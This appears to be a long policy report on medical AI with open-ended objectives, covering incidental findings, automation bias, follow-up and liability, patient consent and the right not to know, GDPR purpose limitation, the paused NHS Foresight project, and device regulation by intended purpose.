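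Kohane and colleagues recommended small panels with a clear reason for each test and an agreed plan for unexpected results. They thought panels covering a sizeable part of the genome were unwise for ordinary care or screening. More accurate tests would not have removed all their worries, because even a perfect test would find the many small pituitary growths and slow prostate cancers that never harm anyone.

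*Taxonomizing, sizing, and overcoming the incidentalome*, a later paper by Kohane, Hsing and Kong, classifies the sources of false positives, including testing many hypotheses across millions of genetic variants and starting from the wrong prior probability that a variant causes disease. A developer can easily make the second error with scans too, by estimating how dangerous a liver spot is from data on cancer patients and then having the software report such spots in people who only have flank pain.

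The comparison with medical AI is closest when the AI checks for a long list of named conditions. Every test in the imaginary panel had a target, so a laboratory could measure its false-positive rate and a doctor could look up how common the disease was. The 2006 proposals depended on those targets, because they included estimating each disease's prevalence in each population and giving doctors software to explain the risks. Nobody can look up the prevalence of "something unusual", so an open objective has the problem of the incidentalome without the figures needed to manage it.

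### Whether clinicians catch wrong outputs

The 363 hours of review would be worthwhile only if the radiologist usually reached the right answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have recently tested for it in several branches of medicine, usually by showing clinicians some incorrect outputs.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software that marked suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on those images slightly less often.

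False alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers found suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the software. The software's marks on that mammogram had suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers.

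The researchers deliberately chose many cases on which the software failed, and there were only ten readers, so the size of the drop would probably be different in an ordinary clinic. But the result is still a concern for open-ended software. The mammography readers seem to have been reassured when the software reported nothing, and in their case the lack of a finding had a clear meaning. When open-ended software reports nothing about an organ, that is only weak evidence that the organ is healthy.

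Experience may only partly protect radiologists from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, with a far higher error rate than a hospital would be likely to tolerate.

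A wrong answer can be more persuasive when it comes with reasons. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians made 736 decisions, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

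The physicians also judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The difference is large, though the numbers are small. Checking the sources was sensible and usually helped, because the assistant was right far more often when its sources supported it, but it misled physicians when a source appeared to support a wrong answer.

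In other experiments clinicians resisted errors better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 observations with AI help. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and by the trial's strict definition its error did harm in 12. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments of the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but appeared to make the errors larger. The advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 29 assessments, so, measured by the study's cut-off, it did slightly more harm than good.

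Clinicians may even be more willing to contradict software than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, two readers assessed each case in turn. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of making the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was AI. But the AI also raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was 80.8% with it and 85.0% without it.

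Training did not solve the problem in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

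Warnings may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 physicians, also with errors in three of six cases. Half of them saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic-light signal for each recommendation that was based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. A hospital could add such a warning cheaply, but it will fail when the other models make the same mistake as the model they are rating.

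Almost all of these clinicians knew what question they were answering, such as whether a patient had breast cancer or which diagnosis fit a described patient, and the researchers knew the right answer. A doctor who receives an unrequested forecast has neither a familiar question nor an easy way to check the forecast. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to software more as its output became harder to verify. If that holds for unsought findings, clinicians will be most inclined to accept the ones they are least able to judge. None of these experiments tested that prediction directly.

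### What follow-up takes

After a finding passes review, someone still has to tell the patient and arrange the next step. Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina gave that job to three *navigators*, staff who had trained as imaging technologists. When a radiologist marked a finding as unexpected but not urgent, a navigator told the patient and the doctor who had ordered the scan, and helped arrange any further care.

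Schwartz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reported the programme's first-year results in *Electronic Health Record Closed-Loop Communication Program for Unexpected Nonemergent Findings*. The navigators handled 3,542 examinations, 0.5% of the 749,649 that the hospitals performed. The median time from scan to notification was 12 days. The programme led to 2,127 further imaging studies and 1,078 referrals to primary care doctors and specialists.

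The most common type of finding was a potential neoplasm, a growth that might be cancer, which appeared in 391 examinations, or 11%. RSNA's *Knowing When to Respond to Incidental Findings* describes the 11% as diagnoses of malignant growths, so accounts differ on how many were cancer. Schwartz and colleagues showed that the programme could reach nearly all the patients and doctors it was meant to reach, but they had no comparison group, and their results don't show whether the extra scans and referrals improved anyone's health.

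The navigator programme could do so partly because radiologists sent it so few examinations. It received 0.5% of them, whereas 3.3% of patients in the Qatar study of stone scans had a major unrelated finding. The two figures come from very different mixes of scans, but a navigator programme clearly depends on someone selecting the findings that matter.

The 100 checks would give such a programme much more work. At 99% specificity, they would raise 10,890 alarms from 10,000 scans. That is three times the number of examinations Duke's navigators handled in a year, from a seventy-fifth as many scans. Even if radiologists rejected every false alarm, 900 findings would remain, a quarter of the navigators' annual load. Health Imaging's *Radiology navigators may save millions from malpractice lawsuits* quotes an estimate that a programme like Duke's would need up to four well-qualified employees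 and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also reports that failures to communicate results account for as many as 23% of malpractice claims in radiology, so going without a programme could also be expensive for a hospital.

### Who answers for a finding only the software saw

At Duke, a radiologist had seen every finding that reached a navigator. But software can produce a finding that no human has noticed, and it may be unclear whether anyone has a duty to act on it. ACR Bulletin (2023) describes how radiology and AI specialists at Emory University tried to settle this question. For scans in current care, most agreed that a physician should review every incidental finding from the software and communicate it as needed, as a radiologist would with a finding made without software.

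The group reached a different view of software that runs over thousands of old scans for research or quality checks. Reviewing every result and contacting every patient might be impracticable, so they suggested weighing the software's accuracy, the diagnosis it was trained to look for, the age of the scans and the staff available. Accuracy and the target diagnosis are hard to establish when the software has an open objective. The group could not agree on whether outputs that a radiologist had rejected should stay in the patient's record, where another doctor or a lawyer might later find them.

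Even in current care, these findings could go without follow-up. ACR's *Tracking Actionable Incidental Findings* reports that specialists who order scans often assume the patient's primary care doctor has seen an incidental finding and will deal with it, and that some patients have no such doctor. The patient with flank pain may leave the emergency department a few hours after the scan. If the software flags the liver that evening, the emergency doctor's shift is over, and the stone specialist may consider the liver someone else's responsibility.

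Lawyers have few precedents to go on. Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues (2024), in *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare*, proposed dividing responsibility by the type of error. If the software's recommendation was wrong, those who trained or programmed it would be responsible for the harm, possibly with the organisation that bought it. If the recommendation was right and the clinician misread or ignored it, the clinician or the hospital would be responsible.

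This division works well for a stone detector, where everyone can find out which party was wrong. It is much less useful when the software reports an "abnormal liver", a surgeon takes a biopsy, the patient bleeds, and the spot turns out to be a harmless cyst. A cyst is arguably an abnormality, so the developer could insist that the report was correct. The surgeon could reply that nobody would have done a biopsy without it. They would be arguing about what the report meant, which would have been settled beforehand if the software had been meant to detect a stated condition.

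Experiments with mock juries suggest that the radiologist would take much of the blame for a missed finding. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people considered hypothetical cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a sign of disease in the chest. In the brain case, just over 56% sided against the radiologist when AI wasn't mentioned, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had flagged the finding, 72.9% sided against the radiologist in the brain case and 78.7% in the chest case, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

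The participants read short descriptions, without the witnesses and lawyers that real jurors hear. Still, a radiologist who knows of such results has a reason to order another scan whenever software flags something, even if the finding looks harmless. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, worries about such defensive medicine. With 11 false alarms for every true one, it could send many healthy people for tests.

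Reading the scan twice might lower the risk. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study in which the same research group gave 282 people a version of the brain case. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result already available, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 53% thought so. A second reading takes time, however, and a hospital that bought the software to speed up its reports may not want the delay.

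Telling jurors how often the software was wrong also made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. In the brain case where both had missed the bleed, the share who sided against the radiologist fell from half to a third once jurors learned the error rate for the software's all-clear results. A radiologist who dismissed one of the rare-condition alarms could tell a court that 11 in 12 of them are false, but would have no such figure for a vague remark about the spine.

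The American Medical Association wants to move more of the risk to developers. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 it called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and that it also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Developers control the design and hold most of the test data, but they can't call the patient about the liver finding. A shield that covered every use of AI would also give clinicians less reason to examine an alarm carefully.

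The hospital is better placed than either of them to make sure someone acts on a finding, because it decides which checks to run and who receives the results. Before it switches on a check for liver lesions, it can name the doctor who will review the alarms and set aside time for the work. It can't do this for "anything abnormal", because a spot on the liver, a weak bone and a forecast of diabetes would each go to a different specialist, and the next finding might not belong to any of them.

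## Consent to findings and uses that cannot be described in advance

A hospital that can't say which doctor would deal with the next finding also can't tell the patient what that finding might be. The patient with flank pain agreed to a scan for a stone. Software might then report a spot on the liver or a five-year risk of diabetes, and the hospital might add the scan to the training data for a model with uses nobody has thought of yet. Critics can argue that no agreement could cover all this:

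1. Consent is valid only if people understand what they are agreeing to.
2. Nobody can describe unsought findings, or the later uses of a general model, in advance.
3. So nobody can give informed consent to a wide objective.

Whether people can consent to findings and uses that nobody can describe in advance depends largely on how much they have to understand. Surgeons already ask for consent to things they can't fully describe. A patient with unexplained abdominal bleeding can agree to an exploratory operation although nobody knows what the surgeon will find. The surgeon can still explain why the operation is necessary, which problems are likely and which steps would need a separate conversation. The patient then knows roughly what could happen and where the surgeon will stop, and most people would call that informed consent.

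A doctor could describe in advance much of what software might find on a stone scan. In the Qatar study, about half of such scans showed something unrelated to the stone, and about one patient in 30 had a major finding. A patient who knew this, and knew that the usual next step is another scan, would be fairly well prepared for a spot on the liver, but not for software inferring a trait that radiologists cannot see in the image. Before Gichoya and colleagues published their experiments, a radiologist could have told a patient in good faith that an X-ray did not reveal race. The premise that findings and uses cannot be described in advance is therefore too strong for visible findings, but about right for traits and uses that nobody has discovered yet.

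### Care, data and being told

The argument also treats consent as a single decision, when the patient has several to make.

| Decision | What the patient chooses | What a wide objective leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Whether to have the scan and any later test | Which tests a finding might lead to |
| Use of data | Whether others may use the images and records for research or training | What the resulting model will be able to do |
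| Being told | Which results to hear about | What kinds of result there will be |

A patient can't express separate choices about treatment, findings and uses of a scan with a single signature at the admissions desk. One patient might want the stone treated and be glad to help research, but not want to hear about an incurable brain disease. Another might want to hear everything but refuse to let a company train software on the scan.

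Mixing up these decisions leads to bad arguments on both sides. A hospital can't assume that a patient who agreed to a scan also agreed to research. Likewise, a radiologist who sees a tumour need not keep quiet about it just because nobody agreed to a search for liver disease. In Europe, hospitals generally don't rely on consent as the legal basis for keeping and using records in ordinary care, so a patient's agreement to treatment does little to determine what the law allows anyone to do with the data.

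Mistakes about care are also easier to repair. If software flags the liver, the doctor can explain the finding and ask again before ordering a biopsy. But a patient can't forget a forecast, and one person's record is difficult to remove from a model after training. The case for deciding in advance is therefore strongest for how data may be used and which findings a patient wants to be told.

### Specific, broad, tiered and dynamic consent

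Researchers have developed several ways of asking, which differ in how much they fix at the start.

| Form | What a person agrees to | Example for an archive of stone scans |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described use | Training a stone detector |
| Broad | A range of uses under stated rules | Any health research that an ethics committee approves |
| Tiered | Some categories and not others | University research but no commercial use |
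| Dynamic | Choices that the person can revise over time | A message about each new project, with a button to refuse |

Specific consent fits the critics' argument best, and so it would rule out most foundation models. Merlin's developers tested it on 752 tasks, and they could not have listed every later use on a form. Even a complete list may not help, because hardly anyone would read a form that named all 1,256 diagnoses in Delphi-2M's forecasts. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argued in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that fully specific consent is an unattainable ideal, and that people use consent to waive particular protections. On this view, patients need to know which protections they are giving up, but they don't need to know everything that may follow.

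Defenders of broad consent say that people can agree to a process and its rules without knowing the results, as they do when they let an arbitrator settle a dispute. UK Biobank's volunteers, for example, agreed to the use of their samples and health records for health-related research, and the organisation decides which projects qualify.

This is a good reply only if the rules exclude something. People who go to arbitration know who will decide, what the dispute is about and roughly how much they could lose. Someone who agrees to "health-related research" knows less, because the term covers both estimating from a scan who smokes and predicting which patients will cost the most to treat. Volunteers would know far more about what they are risking if a rule barred insurers and employers from using the model, even though the rule wouldn't describe any project.

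The hardest case is a process that changes after people have agreed to it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) asks whether consent to one research project lets researchers put the data into a general model with unforeseen uses. It recommends building the limits of consent into the system's permissions, so that they apply whenever software retrieves data, analyses it or trains on it. An agent comparing the patient with 50,000 others would then get only the records of people whose consent covered the comparison. This works for controlling access to records, but it doesn't help much once training has finished, because a user of the model no longer needs the records.

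Tiered consent is better suited to deciding which findings people are told about, because most people can say whether they want to hear about treatable conditions. But someone has to write the categories before the findings arrive, and a finding may not fit any of them.

Dynamic consent asks patients again whenever something new comes up, but keeping their attention is difficult. Suppose a hospital sends patients 20 requests over a few years, nine in ten of those still taking part answer each one, and anyone who misses a request never comes back. The share still answering at the end is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The hospital has to treat everyone else's silence as either permission or refusal, so in practice it decides for them by setting the default. If it treats silence as permission, the scheme goes back to being broad consent.

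People can therefore give informed consent to some broad objectives for the use of their data if the rules are clear, exclude the uses they would most object to, and stay in force. This refutes the critics' general conclusion, but it does not justify a hospital telling patients only that their data may help to improve care.

### The right not to know

Rules about data don't settle what to tell the patient. Article 10 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, signed at Oviedo, Spain, in 1997, entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, but "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". In exceptional cases, national law may restrict both rights in the patient's interests. The convention binds only countries that have ratified it, and neither Britain nor Germany has.

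The case for such a right is clearest with a disease nobody can prevent. One of the Stockholm doctors imagined a 22-year-old whose ECG indicated a raised risk of Huntington's disease. The patient would have to live with that knowledge without being able to prevent the disease. Some people would still want to know so they could plan their lives, but others would not, and the doctor can't tell which this patient would prefer without asking.

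Asking patients whether they want to know about a finding can reveal it. If the doctor phones after the test and asks, "Would you want to know if you were at risk of a serious brain disease?", the patient will guess why. How much the question reveals depends on whom the hospital asks. For one of the rare conditions from the hundred checks, at 99% specificity, being asked raises a patient's probability of having the disease from 0.1% to about 8% if the hospital asks only patients whose scans raised an alarm. The question reveals nothing about a patient's result if the hospital asks everyone before the scan.

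The remedy is to ask every patient in advance whether they want such findings, which is roughly the policy American geneticists adopted. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome also look for dangerous variants in 56 genes and report them regardless of the patient's preference. Many people objected, and in 2014 the college agreed that patients could decline the extra analysis beforehand.

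That solution relied on a list of 56 genes. A hospital using software that reports anything abnormal can't ask about each disease in advance. It could instead ask which kinds of findings the patient wants to hear about, such as serious and treatable ones, or serious and untreatable ones. A patient can answer without knowing which disease will turn up, so the paradox is less of an obstacle to wide objectives than it first appears.

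Someone must still put each finding in the right category. This is simple for an aortic aneurysm. But a doctor who receives a new kind of forecast may not know whether early treatment would help, and doesn't know whether the forecast is true if nobody has validated it. The doctor can't use the patient's stated wishes to decide what to do about a finding that might be serious, might be treatable and might be a mistake.

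The hospital also has to be able to withhold the finding. In the United States, federal rules against blocking access to health information mean that patients can usually read a radiology report online as soon as it is final, sometimes before their doctor has seen it. A right not to know offers them little protection if the software has already written the forecast into the report.

### What patients want and what relatives need

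Kwee and colleagues propose hiding irrelevant organs from the radiologist, but they also cite a survey in which most patients said they wanted unrequested findings reported. Their proposal would deprive those patients of information they say they value.

Middleton, Morley and colleagues (2016) questioned 6,944 people in 75 countries for a larger survey in genetics, *Attitudes of nearly 7000 health professionals, genomic researchers and publics toward the return of incidental results from sequencing research*. Of the respondents, 98% were interested in learning about preventable, life-threatening conditions in themselves. They found the survey through the media, social networks and professional mailing lists, so people interested in genetics were probably overrepresented.

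The same respondents did not expect researchers to go looking for such findings. Surveys showing that people want to hear what someone has noticed don't show that they want anyone to search, so they can't justify software designed to do that.

Preferences also depend on what people imagine will happen next. Someone who pictures an early cancer and a cure will want to be told. A survey that described the woman with the harmless liver spot, and all the tests it led to, might get a different answer. Even if 98% of 10,000 patients want a result, 200 do not. The majority view is a good reason to report serious, treatable findings by default, but patients should still be able to refuse.

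One person's wish not to know, or not to tell, can leave a relative in danger. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*, which the High Court in London decided in 2020, doctors knew that a man had Huntington's disease, which each of his children had a one-in-two chance of inheriting. He refused to let the doctors tell his pregnant daughter, and they respected his refusal. She later learned that she had inherited the disease. The judge held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his interest in confidentiality, but that they had not breached that duty.

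Relatives have a strong claim to know about a finding when it is reliable, inherited and useful to them. A BRCA variant usually meets these conditions, but a risk score from a scan for stones usually doesn't. Hospitals therefore have a reason to tell relatives about a few well-understood findings they would otherwise not disclose, but this doesn't justify reporting everything software can infer.

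### Findings made by researchers

A researcher who notices a tumour in a dataset may not know whose it is. The European Union addressed this problem in Regulation 2025/327, which created the European Health Data Space. Researchers and companies will be able to apply through it to use health records from across the EU. The rules on this secondary use will apply to most kinds of data from March 2029.

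Under the regulation, a data user who makes a significant finding about a person's health must report it to the health data access body, the national authority that granted access. The access body tells the data holder, such as the hospital that supplied the scan. The data holder then informs the patient or the doctor treating them, under conditions set by national law. People may ask not to receive such findings. The user never contacts the patient, because the regulation forbids users from trying to identify anyone.

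This route seems sensible for a researcher who happens to find one obvious tumour, but it will be harder to apply to an agent that searches everything. Most alarms from the hundred checks would be false, and the researcher would have no way to examine the patients. Reporting every alarm would leave hospitals that never asked for the search to check them all, but if none were reported, patients whose alarms were true would not be told. Much will depend on how national authorities interpret "significant", especially whether it can include an unvalidated forecast.

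The duty also can't be met when the data are truly anonymous, because nobody can trace the finding back to a patient. Researchers can use coded data that someone else can link to a name, or they can use anonymous data, which protects privacy more completely but prevents them from warning anyone.

### Purpose limitation and its research exception

European law also protects people who could not foresee how others would use their data. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars them from further processing the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, an organisation considers how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards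 exist. A hospital would probably pass this test if it used stone scans to check the quality of its own radiology, but would almost certainly fail if it sold risk scores to an insurer.

The same article says that further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible, as long as the researchers follow safeguards such as using no more data than they need. They must still have a legal basis, and health data require an additional justification, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the research. The regulation's preamble also says that researchers often can't state their full purpose when they collect data, and that people may consent to "certain areas of scientific research".

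The exception is sensible for ordinary studies, which end with a result. It fits a general model less well, because training the model may be research, but the finished model is a tool that others can use for other purposes. An organisation could rely on the exception to train a model and then use the model to decide which patients to call in for screening. The organisation would need a separate justification for using the screened patients' data, but the people in the training data would have no further say.

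Recent legal changes have mostly made research easier. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, including commercial work. It also puts consent to an area of research into the law itself. Researchers who rely on such consent must let people agree to only part of the research where the research purposes allow, a modest form of tiered consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar loosening in the EU, which would treat further processing of data for research as compatible with the original purpose without the usual test.

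### Extending the limit to trained models

Purpose limitation applies to personal data, and the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. If a model trained on patients' records no longer contains data relating to an identifiable person, its owner can argue that the original purpose no longer restricts its use. Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, regard this as a serious gap. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), they propose that the law require anyone who trains a model to define its purpose, and then restrict the model to that purpose. They worry most that someone will reuse medical models, or their anonymised training data, to score insurance risks or screen job applicants.

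Their proposal to limit the model would protect both the people who sign a consent form and those who don't. Even the best consent form protects only the person who signs it. Suppose 10,000 volunteers let researchers train a model that infers smoking from abdominal scans. An insurer could then apply it to a patient who refused to take part. The volunteers' consent was valid, but the patient's refusal made no difference because the model had learned to infer smoking from other people's scans.

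A strict rule would also prevent some good uses. Delphi-2M and Curiosity are valuable partly because one training run can serve many purposes, including some that nobody planned. The rule would require a new justification, or even a new model, each time a hospital wanted to ask a different question. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier could reply that the rule is meant to require this, since society ought to decide whether a new use is acceptable before it begins.

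A more practical problem is that developers can state a purpose as broad as "predicting health outcomes", which would permit nearly everything, rather than one as narrow as "detecting obstructive kidney stones on CT". The law would need a standard for how specific a purpose has to be, and a way to check copies of the model that had left its owner's control. A large English project has already shown that a lot can depend on the wording.

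### Foresight

In December 2023, researchers at University College London and King's College London received approval to train a national version of Foresight, a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's record. According to the *Foresight AI case study* from NHS England, which runs the health service in England, the training data held more than 10 billion events, of over 40,000 types, from the records of about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023. NHS England removed names and other direct identifiers. The researchers worked inside its Secure Data Environment, a computing platform where anything they want to take out must be checked first.

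Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity whose data science centre arranged the researchers' access, lists 29 datasets in its register entry for the project, *CCU078*. They include hospital admissions, deaths, maternity care, mental health services and prescriptions. Another contained coded records from general practitioners (GPs), which NHS England had collected under emergency rules for COVID-19 planning and research.

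Nobody asked the 57 million people for their consent, and the emergency rules did not require it. Patients could refuse to share their GP records, but ZME Science reports that this opt-out did not cover other sources, such as hospital visits and vaccination records. The restriction to COVID-19 protected those records instead.

The team publicised the model in May 2025. Within weeks, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that it had not known the GP data was being used. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that the committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer investigated. Kamila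 Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, said in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

GPs had a legal stake in this as well as a professional one. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each practice is the data controller for its own patients' records, which means it decides how to share them and is responsible for that decision. The practices had supplied the data under the emergency rules for a stated purpose, and their patients would naturally expect an explanation from them if someone used it for another.

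#### Whether it was COVID-19 research

According to the register entry, most models built during the pandemic answered "single, narrow questions", such as a hospital patient's risk of dying from COVID-19, and could not adapt when the questions changed. A general model could help identify vulnerable people early in the next pandemic. Chris Tomlinson, who led the research, argued in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH) that only national data could represent minority groups and rare diseases properly. Both arguments are reasonable, and a pandemic does affect far more than infections, because people also miss treatment for other conditions.

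Yet the same register entry describes "a single model for all diseases in all individuals" and lists virtual screening and simulated trials of medication changes among the possible benefits. In a set of slides titled *Foresight*, Ellershaw (2025), one of the project's researchers, says the model can predict the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary. NHS England's case study lists uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" as a future aim, which suggests the team accepted the restriction for the time being but hoped to go further.

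The permitted use was narrow, while the training objective was about as broad as a medical objective can be. The team could honestly promise to study only the pandemic, but it could not train a model to predict every next event without the model learning about other conditions. The project may well have complied if the restriction applied to the questions researchers used the model to answer, but compliance is much harder to defend if it applied to what they built from the records. The emergency rules predated the project by more than three years, and the dispute showed that they had done little to settle which reading was right.

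#### The argument about approval and safeguards

NHS England told Digital Health that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data-sharing agreement. medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, disputes the significance of that review. Its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), cites official minutes that date the advisory group's discussions to June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight did not begin until late 2023. Both statements can be true, because the GPs had reviewed an umbrella agreement for research on COVID-19 and heart disease, and HDR UK's own board then approved individual projects under it.

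Broad consent has the same weakness. The advisory group agreed to a process that was later used to approve a kind of project the group had never discussed. According to medConfidential, NHS England ended this separate approval route in June 2025 and sent the projects waiting in it to its own independent advisory group, which did not support most of them at first. That group's doubts suggest that the two routes applied different standards, though they don't prove that it would have rejected Foresight.

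The parties also argued about whether the records were anonymous. The researchers announced that "personal information has been stripped away". medConfidential replied that NHS England had replaced names and numbers with a code but left the medical events and their dates in place. A woman who has given birth three times probably has a unique set of dates, and anyone who recognised them could read the rest of her history. Under the ICO's guidance, coded data of this kind are still personal data.

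NHS England's safeguards answer part of this concern. Only approved researchers could enter the secure environment, the model stayed inside it, and the companies that supplied computing power could see neither the records nor the model. There is no evidence that anyone identified a patient. But the GPs objected mainly to what the data were used for, and controlling who sees the data does not ensure that they are used only for the promised purpose.

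Withdrawal of consent is also hard to honor once the model has been trained. The team could remove one person's record by retraining the model from the beginning without it, but with 10 billion events, they are unlikely to do this every time a patient changes their mind. ZME Science slightly overstates the problem when it says removal after training is impossible.

#### Where the project stands

Foresight was still paused in the latest accounts from 2026, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that nobody has submitted the project for approval since the pause. According to a preprint from August 2026, quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the researchers had by then trained several versions of Foresight, generated predictions for "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes" and begun to measure their accuracy when the project was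 paused. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. The public therefore has no performance figures to judge the benefits that ministers and officials praised in 2025.

The ICO's conclusions are difficult to establish. medConfidential reports that the ICO found NHS England, not HDR UK, to be the data controller, and accepted NHS England's view of Foresight as a COVID-19 project. In the same article, it says the ICO found that HDR UK had not followed NHS England's rules. medConfidential is a hostile source, and it believes the investigation report is not public. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that in September 2025 the regulator answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight but withheld part of that correspondence.

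It has not even been clear who was responsible. The minutes NHS England (2025) published for the umbrella application list 16 universities as data controllers and HDR UK as the applicant. A patient who wanted to object would have had to choose among the universities, HDR UK, NHS England and their own GP.

medConfidential thinks a model like Foresight should never leave the secure environment. Researchers could test it there and publish what they learned, for example that a drug works better for a certain group of patients. Other people can check and challenge a claim like that, whereas a very large model might hold traces of patients' records that nobody can find. This would be a workable version of the limit that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want, since whoever ran the environment could refuse new uses. It would also mean that doctors could not use the model's forecasts directly, which was much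 of the point of building it.

### The same GP data, with consent

In February 2026 the government opened the GP data to research beyond COVID-19, on different terms. Gray (2026) explains in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* that NHS England must now share participants' records with approved studies if the participants have explicitly consented, or if they lack the capacity to consent and the law permits their inclusion. The three organisations applying were UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England. They may pass the data on to other researchers only through a secure environment.

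NHS England audited how the three had obtained consent, and its advisory group examined the forms. A further panel, which included the National Data Guardian and representatives of both GP organisations from the Foresight dispute, reviewed the results and was satisfied. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service* also names NHS England as the data controller, so patients know whom to hold responsible.

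GP practices had no choice about the new purpose. Gray notes that they are legally required to provide the data, although they need not do anything because NHS England already holds it. medConfidential sees the change as the formal end of the promise to use the data only for COVID-19. That is accurate for the collection as a whole, but the promise changes only for patients who joined one of the studies and agreed to share their records. NHS England (2026) amended its public notice on 11 February to explain this.

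Foresight could not have used this route, because its 57 million patients had never consented, but a similar model could. Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on UK Biobank, and a future team might add the volunteers' GP records and train a much more capable model. Most of those volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, when nobody could have described a generative model of their medical future to them. They knew no more about this use than Foresight's patients did, but they had chosen to take part and had accepted that others would decide on projects they could not foresee.

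That choice means using a smaller and less representative dataset. UK Biobank has fewer than 1% as many people as Foresight did, and its volunteers are not typical of the country. A model trained only on volunteers may work worst for people who don't volunteer, including the minority groups that Tomlinson wanted to represent. Recruiting a wider range of people might fix this. Our Future Health hopes to enrol five million, which would still leave out most of England.

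## Regulating devices by their intended purpose

A company that has consent from everyone in its training data may still not be free to sell the resulting model for use on patients, because data law covers only the records used to train the model and the product itself falls under device law. Regulators start with a short statement of the product's purpose, then decide how risky it is, what evidence it needs and what its maker may claim. That statement is easy to write for a stone detector but very hard for a product meant to answer any question about health.

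### How the law establishes a purpose

| Law | Term | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation (2017) | Intended purpose | The label, instructions, promotional material and the maker's clinical evaluation |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Intended purpose | Much the same material plus the technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use |
| US device rules | Intended use | The "objective intent" of those responsible for the labelling, shown by their statements, the product's design and how they sell it |
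| UK Medical Devices Regulations (2002) | Intended purpose | The label, instructions and promotional material |

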